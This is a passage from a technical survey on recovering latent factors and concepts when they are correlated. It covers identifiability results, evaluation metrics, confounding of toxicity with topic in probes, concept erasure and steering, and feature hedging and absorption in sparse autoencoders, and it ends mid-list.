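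Li and colleagues recover each factor up to reordering and an invertible function. Their tests on human movement measure forecast accuracy, which does not show that the codes match individual joints. An October 2026 paper, *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity*, also recovers individual factors when they have both instantaneous and lagged links, using an auxiliary variable that changes how the factors evolve.

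Sparsity can also apply to what changes between groups. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) starts from an iVAE with normal factors in which only the means change, which recovers the factors only up to a linear mixture. It also assumes that each treatment of the cells shifts only a few factors. If one treatment shifts only z₁ and another only z₂, rotating the codes by 45° would make each treatment shift both codes, so the sparsest solution keeps z₁ and z₂ separate. Sparse shift autoencoders apply a similar idea to language models.

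This assumption can favor the wrong solution when the groups themselves cause the correlation. In the example with means of ±2, both factors shift between the groups. Their sum also shifts, but their difference does not, so the sparsest solution would be the sum and difference rather than the original factors.

### When every combination occurs

Factorised support means that every combination of factor values occurs, however rarely. If two such factors each range from −1 to 1, their values fill a square, perhaps very unevenly. If an encoder outputs their sum and difference, each divided by √2, the codes fill a diamond. Each code can reach 1.41, but they can't both reach it at once, so the support of the codes does not factorise.

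For linear mixing and factors with a limited range, this is enough to recover the factors up to order, scale and a shift, whatever their correlation. An invertible linear map that turns a box into another box with sides along the axes can only reorder, rescale and shift the factors. The argument fails for normal factors, whose support is the whole plane before and after any rotation. It also fails for general nonlinear mixing, because a nonlinear map can swirl the inside of a square without moving its edges. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention a theorem for polynomial mixing that requires further conditions on the support.

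Roth and colleagues proposed a training term based on this idea in 2022, but it has no guarantee of recovering the factors. For each pair of codes, it combines every value of one code in a batch with every value of the other, measures how far each combination is from the nearest real pair, and penalises the largest distance. With unlimited data, the penalty is 0 for the square and 1 for the diamond. The method still depends on the network favouring the right solution among nonlinear ones.

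In experiments with more than 20,000 models, adding this term to a β-VAE generally improved DCI-D on uncorrelated test images. Besides the Shapes3D results described earlier, the scores were:

| Training data | β-VAE | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, independent factors | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| dSprites, one correlated pair (σ = 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| MPI3D, independent factors | 0.26 | 0.33 |
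| MPI3D, one correlated pair (σ = 0.1) | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Shapes3D, one factor correlated with all others (σ = 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| MPI3D, one factor correlated with all others (σ = 0.2) | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The gains are real, but most of these scores are still far from full disentanglement. One likely reason is that batches seldom contain the rare factor combinations the argument depends on. At σ = 0.1, with factors scaled from 0 to 1, the two correlated factors are within 0.3 of each other in nearly all images. On data in this band, the penalty is about 0.49 for clean codes, because the missing corners are far from any data. It is only about 0.15 for codes that represent the sum and difference of the factors, each divided by √2. The penalty may therefore favour mixed codes for a strongly correlated pair, as an independent prior does. If so, the improvement came mostly from pairs of factors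 that were not directly correlated.

Roth and colleagues also suggest using the penalty to compare models when no labels are available. Models with lower penalties on the training data tended to have better disentanglement scores on test data, though less reliably when the factors were strongly correlated in training.

### When dependence helps

In some models, factors are recoverable only because they are dependent. *Blessing of dependence* (Gu, 2022) studies binary factors observed only through noisy measurements, such as infections detected by imperfect tests. Each test responds to just one infection, and the learner must estimate the tests' error rates and how often each combination of infections occurs.

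Suppose there are two infections with two yes-or-no tests each. If the infections are independent, the model has 10 unknowns: four error rates and one prevalence for each infection. The data split into two unrelated tables with three free numbers each, and six numbers can't determine 10 unknowns. If the infections are dependent, the model has 11 unknowns, but the joint results of all four tests provide 15 numbers. Having enough numbers doesn't guarantee a unique solution, but Gu proves that with exactly two tests per infection, the unknowns can be recovered if and only if the infections are dependent.

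The reason is easier to see in a similar model with normal variables, which Gu also mentions. Let y₁ and y₂ measure z₁ with strengths a₁ and a₂, and let y₃ measure z₂ with strength a₃. The factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the measurement noise is independent. Then

Cov(y₁, y₂) = a₁a₂, Cov(y₁, y₃) = ρa₁a₃, Cov(y₂, y₃) = ρa₂a₃

and therefore

a₁² = Cov(y₁, y₂) Cov(y₁, y₃) / Cov(y₂, y₃)

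The measurement of z₂ acts as a third measurement of z₁. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes 0/0, and the data determine only the product a₁a₂. If ρ is small but nonzero, the formula works in principle but needs a lot of data. Gu proposes checking whether the tests for different infections are statistically dependent before trusting the estimates.

This result is consistent with correlation harming VAEs, because each measurement in Gu's model responds to one factor, whereas a pixel usually responds to many. The theorem also shows only that error rates and probabilities can be recovered. Each patient's infections remain uncertain as long as the tests are imperfect.

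### Tests on a real system

Researchers usually test these methods on data simulated to match the methods' assumptions. Gamella and colleagues instead used a light tunnel, a box with a coloured lamp, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several light sensors. The factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The researchers control these settings, so they could give them whatever distribution each method assumes. The only real-world element was then the physical process that produces the measurements. A network trained with labels could recover all five factors from the images.

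They tested three methods, each on real data and on data from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel:

- The interventional method assumed a linear causal model with normal noise. With 60,000 images, its MCC was 0.89 on simulated data but 0.29 on real data. On real data, it also produced a very different causal graph each time they trained it.
- The multi-view method consistently recovered the three colours shared by the camera and the light sensors. It failed to recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, even though each angle sensor measures its filter almost directly. The image encoder had not learned the angles.
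- CITRIS, a time-series method that knows which factor someone changed at each step, failed on both kinds of data. The average R² between codes and their assigned factors was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data.

Noise is the likely cause of the interventional method's failure. The theorem assumes that the factors determine the image exactly, and the method has to detect fairly subtle differences between distributions. The other two methods did about equally badly on simulated data, so their failures probably have more to do with training than with the theorems, which describe perfect fits but don't guarantee that training will find one.

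The multi-view success is also only a partial test of the guarantee that the codes contain all the shared information and nothing else. A high R² for the shared factors confirms that the information is there, but not that the filter angles are absent. Because the factors were correlated, the R² for the filter angles would be above zero even if the codes excluded them.

The test is also limited because the dependence among the factors was artificial, so it provides little evidence about whether real factors follow the assumed causal models. It covers one method from each family, and Gamella and colleagues found that implementation details strongly affected some results.

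### Which metric can check which guarantee?

MCC is the wrong metric for a guarantee up to a linear mixture. The guarantee is that each factor is some linear combination of all the codes, whereas MCC compares factors with single codes. In the example with normally distributed factors that correlate at 0.8 and differ between groups only in their means, rotating the codes by any angle leaves the fit unchanged. The MCC is 0.97 after a rotation of 20° and 0.63 after one of 45°, but both results fully satisfy the theorem. Training could end at either, so a low MCC would not refute the theorem, nor would a high one show that the method separates the factors. A linear regression on all the codes gives an R² of 1 in both cases.

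Joshi and colleagues' advice to prefer R² for correlated factors therefore suits this grade. For a theorem that guarantees separate factors, MCC is the better check, but the test data should have independent factors, which are easy to produce in a simulation. Adding DCI-D helps detect small leaks, because MCC on independent factors is still 0.995 when each code contains 0.1 times the other factor.

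T-MEX suits guarantees that allow only certain factors to mix. However, a theorem may permit a factor's code to contain that factor's surrounding parent without requiring it. Marking that link as expected would count a code without the parent as an error, even though that code is cleaner, so it is better to leave the pair out of the count.

How exactly a factor must be recovered also depends on its use. Yao and colleagues point out that an invertible function of a confounder is enough to adjust for it, but estimating an average effect on a hidden outcome requires recovering the outcome on its actual scale.

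| Setting | What the learner recovers | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, normal factors, only means change | a linear mixture of the factors | R² of a linear regression on all codes |
| Groups, normal factors, means and variances change | each factor up to order, scale and shift | Pearson MCC and DCI-D on decorrelated data |
| Perfect interventions with linear mixing, or with a linear causal model and normal noise | each factor up to order and scale | Pearson MCC and DCI-D on decorrelated data |
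| Perfect interventions, no restriction on form | an invertible function of each factor | Spearman MCC on decorrelated data, or T-MEX |
| Time series with sparse links | an invertible function of each factor | Spearman MCC on decorrelated data, or T-MEX |
| Soft interventions with linear mixing, or general environments | each factor, possibly mixed with some of its causes | T-MEX without the permitted pairs |
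| Views that share factors | an invertible function of the shared block | nonlinear R² for the shared factors and conditional independence tests for the rest |
| Factorised support, limited range, linear mixing | each factor up to order, scale and shift | Pearson MCC and DCI-D on decorrelated data |
| Dependent binary factors with two measurements each | error rates and joint probabilities | comparison with the true values |

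## How do toxicity and topic confound tests of language models?

The recovery theorems rely on interventions, groups or several views of the same scene, which collections of online comments seldom provide. Researchers testing whether a language model represents toxicity separately from topic mostly have to use labelled comments, in which the two concepts are strongly dependent, so a method that has found only topic can appear to have found toxicity.

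### Why toxicity labels depend on topic

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people away. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of all comments were toxic, as in the test set, then more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

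Civil Comments, a collection of about 1.8 million comments from news sites, has a similar pattern. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that 8% of all comments are toxic. The share is 28% for comments that mention homosexuality, 23% for heterosexuality, 21% for transgender people, 15% for men and 14% for women. The high share for heterosexuality suggests that the topic of sexual orientation attracts toxic comments, whichever group they mention.

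This barely shows up in a correlation coefficient. Raters labelled the identities mentioned in 450,000 of the comments, and about 11,000 of those comments mention homosexuality. If 8% of the labelled comments are toxic, the correlation between toxicity and mentioning homosexuality is only about 0.12, because so few comments mention it.

Some of the dependence comes from how researchers choose comments. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that at most 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample would contain few abusive ones. Many dataset makers therefore search for keywords and subjects known to attract abuse. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls this topic-biased sampling.

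One popular collection of 16,165 tweets contained many about women as football commentators. "Commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this collection and applied it to 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, though at most 5% were abusive. Within the collection, the classifier had an F1 score of 80.5 out of 100 (F1 combines the share of abusive tweets found with the share of flagged tweets that are abusive). Removing 25 topic words lowered this to 74.7, and on five other datasets the score was between 53 and 62. Authorship was another shortcut, since 99% of the racist tweets came from a single author.

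Non-toxic examples can be unrepresentative too. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) found that topics specific to Wikipedia were overrepresented in the non-toxic comments of a Wikipedia dataset. Removing those topics improved performance on other datasets without reducing it on the original one.

Annotation can also confound toxicity with dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues. They found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as other tweets to be labelled offensive in widely used hate-speech datasets. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its probable dialect, so the words alone don't explain the labels.

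Language models now do some of this labelling, and they have their own biases. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared their labels with those of crowd raters on 1.25 million Civil Comments. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so toxicity rises with depth in Haiku's labels, even though it falls slightly in the crowd's.

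Toxicity and topic would still be somewhat correlated even with better sampling and annotation, because people who insult a group usually name it. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) points out that the link between abuse and certain keywords comes partly from the nature of abusive language.

### A topic detector that looks like a toxicity detector

Suppose a dataset has 500 comments about immigration, of which 400 are toxic, and 500 on other subjects, of which 100 are toxic. A detector that recognises only the topic, and labels every comment about immigration toxic and the rest non-toxic, is right about 800 of the 1,000, or 80%. The correlation between its output and toxicity is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

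Yet the topic detector cannot tell a toxic comment on immigration from a polite one. Accuracy doesn't reveal this even when computed separately for each topic. It is still 80% for both, because the detector guesses the more common label in each. A better measure is the AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random non-toxic one, with ties counting half. The detector's AUC is 0.80 on the whole dataset but 0.5 within either topic, which is no better than guessing.

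Detectors that respond to both concepts are harder to identify. The table compares four possible scores, with toxicity and topic each coded as 0 or 1. The last column measures how well a score separates comments on immigration from equally toxic comments on other subjects. The ideal value there is 0.5.

| Score | AUC, all comments | AUC within each topic | AUC, toxic comments off the topic against non-toxic ones on it | AUC for topic at equal toxicity |
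|---|---|---|---|---|
| topic | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| toxicity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| toxicity + 0.5 × topic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| toxicity + 2 × topic | 0.96 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses a score like the one in the third row to show that prediction can be perfect despite mixing. The score in the last row is worse because it ranks every polite comment on immigration above every toxic comment on other topics, even though its AUC is 0.96 overall and 1 within each topic. Dixon and colleagues warned of this problem using simulated scores for three groups, where the AUC was 0.93 within each group but 0.79 for the groups combined.

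### Probes that read the topic

A toxicity probe is usually a linear classifier trained on a language model's hidden states, the vectors that the model computes as it processes a text. On the invented dataset, a probe could reach 80% accuracy by detecting topic alone, compared with 50% for guessing, though it wouldn't necessarily rely on topic.

Klein trained many linear probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using data in which the target concept and a second concept agreed 90% of the time. In one setting, the target was a restaurant review's opinion of the service and the second concept was its opinion of the food. To measure how much the opinion of the food affected the service score, Klein took reviews edited to change only that opinion and divided the average change in the service score by the gap in score between good and bad service.

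For Qwen, nine probes were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, and changing the food opinion moved their service scores by 54% to 83% of the gap. For Gemma, the range was 25% to 63%. Accuracy did not reliably predict which probes were less sensitive to the second concept. Across Klein's four main settings, the rank correlation between accuracy and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38.

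Klein also trained toxicity probes on Civil Comments, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the second concept. At 90% agreement, the most accurate probes tended to rank non-toxic comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither, as in the last row of the table. At 70% agreement, they mostly ranked such pairs correctly. The invented dataset falls between these, at 80% agreement. All three datasets are far more correlated than Civil Comments as a whole, so Klein's result shows what can happen with deliberately skewed training sets and doesn't estimate the effect in ordinary ones.

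An experiment on images found something similar. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained ordinary probes for 148 kinds of object, then collected images that each probe wrongly identified as containing its object. New probes trained with these images as positive examples, and without any images of the object itself, still recognised the real objects with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The result may overstate how much probes rely on context, though, because the wrongly identified images could share some of the object's own features, such as its shape.

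One might expect a probe to ignore topic if the hidden states contain a perfect toxicity signal. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that it may not. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the closest example. A small case shows why. Suppose the hidden states consist of a clean toxicity code and a clean topic code, and four kinds of comment have these values:

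- toxic, about immigration: (1, 1)
- non-toxic, about something else: (−1, −1)
- toxic, about something else: (3, −1)
- non-toxic, about immigration: (−3, 1)

The toxicity code alone classifies every comment correctly, with a margin of 1. The sum of the two codes is equally accurate but has a larger margin, 2/√2 = 1.41, so the probe gives topic as much weight as toxicity. This happens because the comments that break the correlation are far from the boundary. If they were borderline, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the best probe would use the toxicity code alone.

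### Erasing toxicity also erases topic

Concept erasure removes a concept from hidden states, either for fairness or to test whether the model was using it. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe for the concept, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats. If the probe has learned the sum of toxicity and topic, the first deletion leaves their difference. A classifier that previously used only the topic then also responds to toxicity.

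Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so a correct method should not have changed them. In one task, the classifier had to detect contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of words such as "never". Erasing the concept eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance at every level of correlation except zero. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task with 80% agreement, a classifier had become more dependent on the concept by the time its accuracy began to fall. These results show that accuracy can fall after erasure even when the model wasn't using the concept, although some researchers take such a fall as evidence that it was.

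Newer methods avoid the unreliable probe, but they can't avoid the dependence. LEACE makes the smallest change to the hidden states that leaves them uncorrelated with the concept. Let t and p be clean codes for toxicity and topic, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with the correlation of 0.6 from the invented dataset. Erasing toxicity with LEACE turns them into

0 and p − 0.6t

The topic code has lost 36% of its variance and now depends on toxicity. If each original code is 1 or −1, the new code is 0.4 or −1.6 for toxic comments and −0.4 or 1.6 for non-toxic ones, so a nonlinear probe can predict toxicity from it perfectly. A linear regression can't, but this is guaranteed only in the original population. If the topics were balanced, the new code would have a correlation of −0.51 with toxicity.

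Deleting only the code t would leave topic intact, so a probe could still predict toxicity from topic with 80% accuracy. This makes a probe's accuracy after erasure hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues found that training a representation to fool a probe reduced the probe's accuracy only to about the level that the correlation alone would give. Perfect removal would give the same accuracy, but the representations still contained the concept.

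*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) notes that a concept cannot be completely erased while the rest of the content is completely preserved if the concept depends on that content. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies this trade-off formally. In the invented dataset, topic has an entropy of 1 bit and shares 0.28 bits with toxicity, so a representation that is independent of toxicity can hold at most 0.72 bits of information about topic.

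In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proposed a correction called SPLICE. Like LEACE, it removes the covariance between the hidden states and the concept being erased, but it also keeps the hidden states' covariance with a second label that the user wants to preserve. They tested it by erasing information about a text's language from the hidden states while preserving information about its toxicity, using test data in which the two were uncorrelated. SPLICE's advantage over LEACE grew as the correlation between language and toxicity in the training data increased.

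The correction does not recover lost information. In the two-code example, SPLICE keeps the same combination as LEACE, p − 0.6t, and scales it up. Holsteg and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after either method. The scaling matters when the rest of the model stays fixed, and it can overshoot. Holsteg and colleagues aimed to erase gender stereotypes about professions from Llama 2 7B while preserving factual gender, as in "waitress". SPLICE raised the effect of factual gender on the odds of "he" over "she" from a factor of 15.7 to 24.3, while LEACE reduced it to 12.1.

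### Steering scored by a biased judge

Steering changes a direction or feature inside a model to alter what it writes, and researchers often use a classifier to check whether the new text is less toxic. Suppose that classifier is the topic detector, and it flags 500 of 1,000 comments that a model writes with the same mix as the invented dataset. If steering makes the model avoid immigration but stay just as rude, measured toxicity falls from 50% to zero. If steering instead makes every comment polite without changing the subject, measured toxicity stays at 50%.

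Real judges have had the same bias, though less extreme. Borkan and colleagues tested Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity classifier, on simple artificial sentences, comparing non-toxic sentences containing "homosexual" with toxic sentences containing other identity terms. Perspective's first version had an AUC of 0.43, worse than guessing, while its sixth reached 0.91. For "gay", the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84. A steering result could therefore depend on the version of the judge. *TriEval* (2026) raises this problem for RealToxicityPrompts, a standard prompt set scored with Perspective, and replaces Perspective with a language model.

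Perspective is due to close at the end of 2026, so more researchers will have to make that replacement. Yue found that all seven language models tested were too likely to flag news comments containing "you". When the models flagged as many comments as the crowd did, their false-positive rates were 3.3 to 5.1 times as high for comments with four or more second-person words as for those with none. Steering that reduced direct address could therefore look like detoxification. But Haiku did not have this bias on conversations with chatbots, so the bias may not affect every steering test.

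High agreement with human raters does not rule out such errors. Yue proves that labels with a Cohen's κ of 0.9 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) could show anything from a fall of 1.30 percentage points per reply level to a rise of 1.65. Errors can create a trend when their rate varies with the property under study, such as topic or reply depth. If they are equally common everywhere, they only shrink an existing trend. Human labels for a random sample of outputs, from before and after steering, would reveal whether the error rate varies. In Yue's simulations, 1,000 well-chosen human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend.

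### Remedies and their limits

Measuring accuracy within each topic exposes a model that detects only topic, but the table shows that it can miss a model whose toxicity scores shift with topic. Evaluations should therefore also include comparisons across topics, such as toxic comments on other subjects against non-toxic ones on immigration. Separate results are also useful because averages hide large differences. For the models in *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), accuracy at detecting toxicity ranged from 41% to 100% depending on the group that the text was about.

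Balancing the invented dataset leaves 100 comments of each kind, 400 in all, and reduces the topic detector's accuracy to 50%. Reweighting would keep all 1,000 comments and give about the precision of 640. Balancing also helps in training. With balanced data, changing the identity group moved Klein's toxicity probes by only 4% to 8% of the gap between toxic and non-toxic comments. The restaurant probes for Qwen did less well, because individual scores still moved by about 25%, though these shifts mostly cancelled out and left a typical net shift of 7%.

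Developers can balance data only for concepts that someone has listed. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 non-toxic passages from Wikipedia articles so that identity terms were no longer unusually common in toxic text. The AUC on artificial sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960, with almost no loss on ordinary comments. Perspective later adopted the approach. Borkan and colleagues found that the newer version was less biased on short comments, which were similar in length to most of the added text, but had changed little on comments of all lengths taken together. It did not improve for Black or Asian people, groups for which the developers had added no text.

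Matched pairs hold the topic fixed. *CG-Probes* (2026), which trains probes to grade patients' questions, pairs each question with a higher-grade one on the same topic. It also puts each cluster of topics in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so that a probe can't succeed by memorizing topics.

Counterfactual pairs change one concept in an existing text. The restaurant reviews in Klein's study come from CEBaB, a dataset in which people rewrote reviews to change the opinion of one aspect, such as food or service, and other people labelled the results. For product reviews and biographies, a language model made the edits and two models checked them. When two other models reviewed the accepted edits that were meant only to add or remove a negation, they flagged 12% to 22% for changing the opinion or a fact, or for producing broken text. Klein therefore also measured the effect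 of swapping neutral words for synonyms, which changed scores very little.

Pairs close to the boundary between toxic and non-toxic are probably the most useful, since the margin example shows that a probe may still use topic despite easy counterexamples. This is a reason to prefer subtle edits over adding an obvious insult.

Tests should also report how a probe responds to each concept. In Klein's study, every highly accurate service probe responded to changes in service by at least 84% of the gap for both models, while the response to food ranged from −10% to 89%. The response to service alone would have made these probes look equally good. Klein also chose among probes by how well they ranked cases in which the two concepts disagreed, and included some probes from which the second concept had been partly erased. For Qwen, this reduced sensitivity to food from 69% to 34% and lowered the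 AUC by only 0.007.

Tests of steering need a topic probe as well as a toxicity probe. But a topic probe trained on comments whose topic and toxicity are correlated may itself respond to toxicity, and could then indicate a change of topic when only the tone has changed. Both probes therefore need balanced training data. Steering often has real side effects too, as *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found with sparse autoencoders, which the next section covers.

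### When topic is part of what makes a text toxic

Whether a text is toxic can depend on whom it is about. "They should not be allowed to vote" is an attack if "they" are Muslims but a statement of ordinary law if "they" are ten-year-olds. *SS-BERT* (2021) objects to methods that simply reduce the weight a classifier gives to identity terms, because those terms can be essential for judging a comment. It instead combines identity terms with a measure of how subjective the comment is.

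Klein's attempt to edit Civil Comments ran into this difficulty. One kind of edit replaced Muslims or LGBTQ people with Christians or straight people, and the other replaced "Christian" with "Muslim". The two checking models accepted only 13% of the first kind and 29% of the second, mostly because changing the group changed the claim. For instance, a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple means something else if the couple is straight. The checking models also differed on toxicity. For the first kind of edit, one marked it as changed in 55% of cases and the other in almost none. Klein left these results out of the main analysis.

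A toxicity detector should therefore separate toxicity from the mere mention of a group, while allowing it to depend on whether the text attacks that group. Complete independence from every mention of the group is the wrong target. A test set for this separation needs polite and neutral comments about the group, as well as insults aimed at other people. It does not need attacks on Muslims that have nothing to do with Muslims, because no such text can exist.

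## Do sparse autoencoders separate correlated concepts?

Sparse autoencoders separate correlated concepts better when used to read a model's hidden states than when used to change them. In one controlled test, most features tracked a single concept, but steering with one feature usually changed several concepts. Training can also reward an autoencoder for mixing concepts that often occur together, and the metrics for detecting this are less reliable with thousands of features.

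### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model's hidden state has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but the model probably represents many more concepts than that by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions without labels. It turns the hidden state a into a longer vector f, whose coordinates are called features, and then rebuilds the hidden state from them:

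f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or positive. A feature's column in W_dec is the direction that it adds to the reconstruction when it is on. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity so that only some features are active for any one input. Top-K SAEs drop the activity penalty and keep only the k largest feature activations.

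Sparse autoencoders are trained to minimize reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, and neither term measures whether the features match concepts. Researchers hope that using one feature per concept gives the lowest loss, but when concepts are correlated, a different set of features can have a lower one.

### Too few features: hedging

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single feature on artificial hidden states containing two concepts. Concept A was present in 25% of inputs, and concept B occurred only alongside A, in a fifth of those cases. Ideally the feature would represent only A, but it also included B, with about a quarter of the weight of A.

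A short calculation gives nearly the same number. Let A and B be perpendicular directions of length 1, so that 20% of inputs equal A, 5% equal A + B and the rest are zero. If the feature points at an angle θ from A towards B, and the SAE rebuilds each input by projecting it onto the feature, the average squared error is

0.20 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ)

A feature that represents only A has θ = 0 and an error of 0.05. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when tan 2θ = 0.5, which gives θ of about 13°. At that angle, the weight of B is tan θ = 0.24 times that of A. This mixed feature has a slightly higher error on inputs that contain A alone, but a much lower error on inputs that contain both A and B.

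Correlation determines how much of B gets in. If a feature fires with strength 1 whenever A is present, and no other feature represents B, the direction with the smallest squared error is

A + [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] B

The bracket is zero for independent concepts and negative for negatively correlated ones, and the experimental results followed this pattern. In the invented comments from the previous section, 80% of the comments about immigration are toxic, compared with 20% of the others. An immigration feature would therefore contain 0.6 of the toxicity direction if toxicity had no feature of its own. Steering with that feature would probably make the text more toxic as well as change its subject.

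A stronger sparsity penalty sometimes prevents hedging, in which a feature for concept A also includes some of a correlated concept B. If B can occur without A, such a feature also fires on inputs that contain B but not A, and the penalty discourages this extra firing. The stronger penalty prevented hedging only when the positive correlation was weak enough. It did not help when B never occurred without A or when the correlation was negative.

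An SAE with one feature for each concept recovered both concepts when they were merely correlated, so this kind of mixing occurs only when an SAE has fewer features than there are concepts. Chanin and colleagues think this is almost certainly the case in practice, because even very wide SAEs seem to miss some of a language model's concepts.

Hedging occurs when an SAE feature contains part of a concept that has no feature of its own. To look for it in a real model, one experiment added 64 features to trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and continued training with and without the additions. If an old feature contained part of a concept that now had its own feature, the old one should move along the new one's direction. The old features moved more along the new features' directions than along random ones at every width from 128 to 65,536 features. The effect was far larger in SAEs with 4,096 features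 or fewer.

Random directions may be too lenient a baseline. Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new features and the ordinary drift of the old ones probably lie mostly in these high-variance directions, so the two could align more than random directions would even without hedging. The small effect that remained in the widest SAEs is therefore weak evidence of hedging, but the steep decline with width fits the theory well.

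### Enough features: absorption

Adding features creates a different problem when one concept always implies another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of the word "short", which starts with S. If an SAE has one clean feature for "short" and another for "starts with S", it has to activate both whenever the word appears. It can activate fewer features by including the "starts with S" direction in the "short" feature and leaving the "starts with S" feature off.

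A sparse autoencoder can represent the word "short" with two features, one for words that start with S and one for "short" itself, or with a single feature that combines both directions. Both solutions reconstruct the input equally well, but the sparsity penalty favors the single feature. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, two features at strength 1 give a penalty of 2, while one feature at strength √2 gives a penalty of about 1.41. With the single-feature solution, the general feature is on for words that start with S, except "short".

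Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One feature detected tokens starting with S fairly well (F1 score of 0.81) but did not fire on "short", where another feature fired instead. Switching off that other feature had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

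A correlation score can stay high despite such a gap. If the general concept is present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, a feature for the general concept that never fires on the specific cases still has a correlation of 0.87 with the general concept.

Narrower SAEs have less absorption but more hedging. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off because they train nested groups of features, each of which must reconstruct the hidden state on its own. This reduces absorption, but the inner groups are narrow SAEs, so they have more hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso improved the balance by changing how much each group counted in training, but they didn't eliminate either problem.

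*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao et al., 2026) proposes a method whose theory allows any dependence among the concepts. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a language model's representation is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the concepts given the text. The method then searches for a sparse way to unmix them. But the theorem guarantees only the mixture, so separating the concepts still depends on sparsity, and it is unclear how well that works for concepts that usually appear together.

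### Sentences with controlled correlations

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues tested SAEs on concepts with known labels. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with four labels:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

One example sentence, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. In the training data, the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain was set at levels from 0 to 1. The concepts were kept independent in the test data, so correlation among them could not inflate MCC. A second experiment, which correlated the past tense with the passive voice, gave largely the same results.

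They fed the sentences to the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, then trained ReLU SAEs, Top-K SAEs, sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) and SpADE on the hidden states. SpADE turns features on according to how close the hidden state is to learned points.

An SSAE is trained to reconstruct the difference between the hidden states of two sentences using as few active coordinates as possible. Like the sparse-shift method for cells described earlier, it relies on the fact that a code that mixes concepts changes in more coordinates than one that separates them. Under suitable assumptions, this provably recovers the concepts, whereas ordinary SAEs have no such guarantee.

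For each value of a concept, such as "science", Mueller and colleagues picked the feature that correlated with it most strongly in the training data. They measured that feature's correlation on the test sentences and averaged these correlations to get an MCC. Unlike the standard MCC, this version allows the same feature to be used for more than one concept.

Linear probes, which learn from labels, scored well above every SAE until the training correlation reached 0.9. The MCC of the probes and SpADE stayed steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then declined, while that of SSAEs stayed steady up to 1. SSAEs and Top-K SAEs were generally the best unsupervised methods. Public SAEs trained on large collections of ordinary text did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences.

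Mueller and colleagues conclude that, with the right kind of SAE, correlations may not matter unless they are nearly complete. There are some reasons to be cautious about this:

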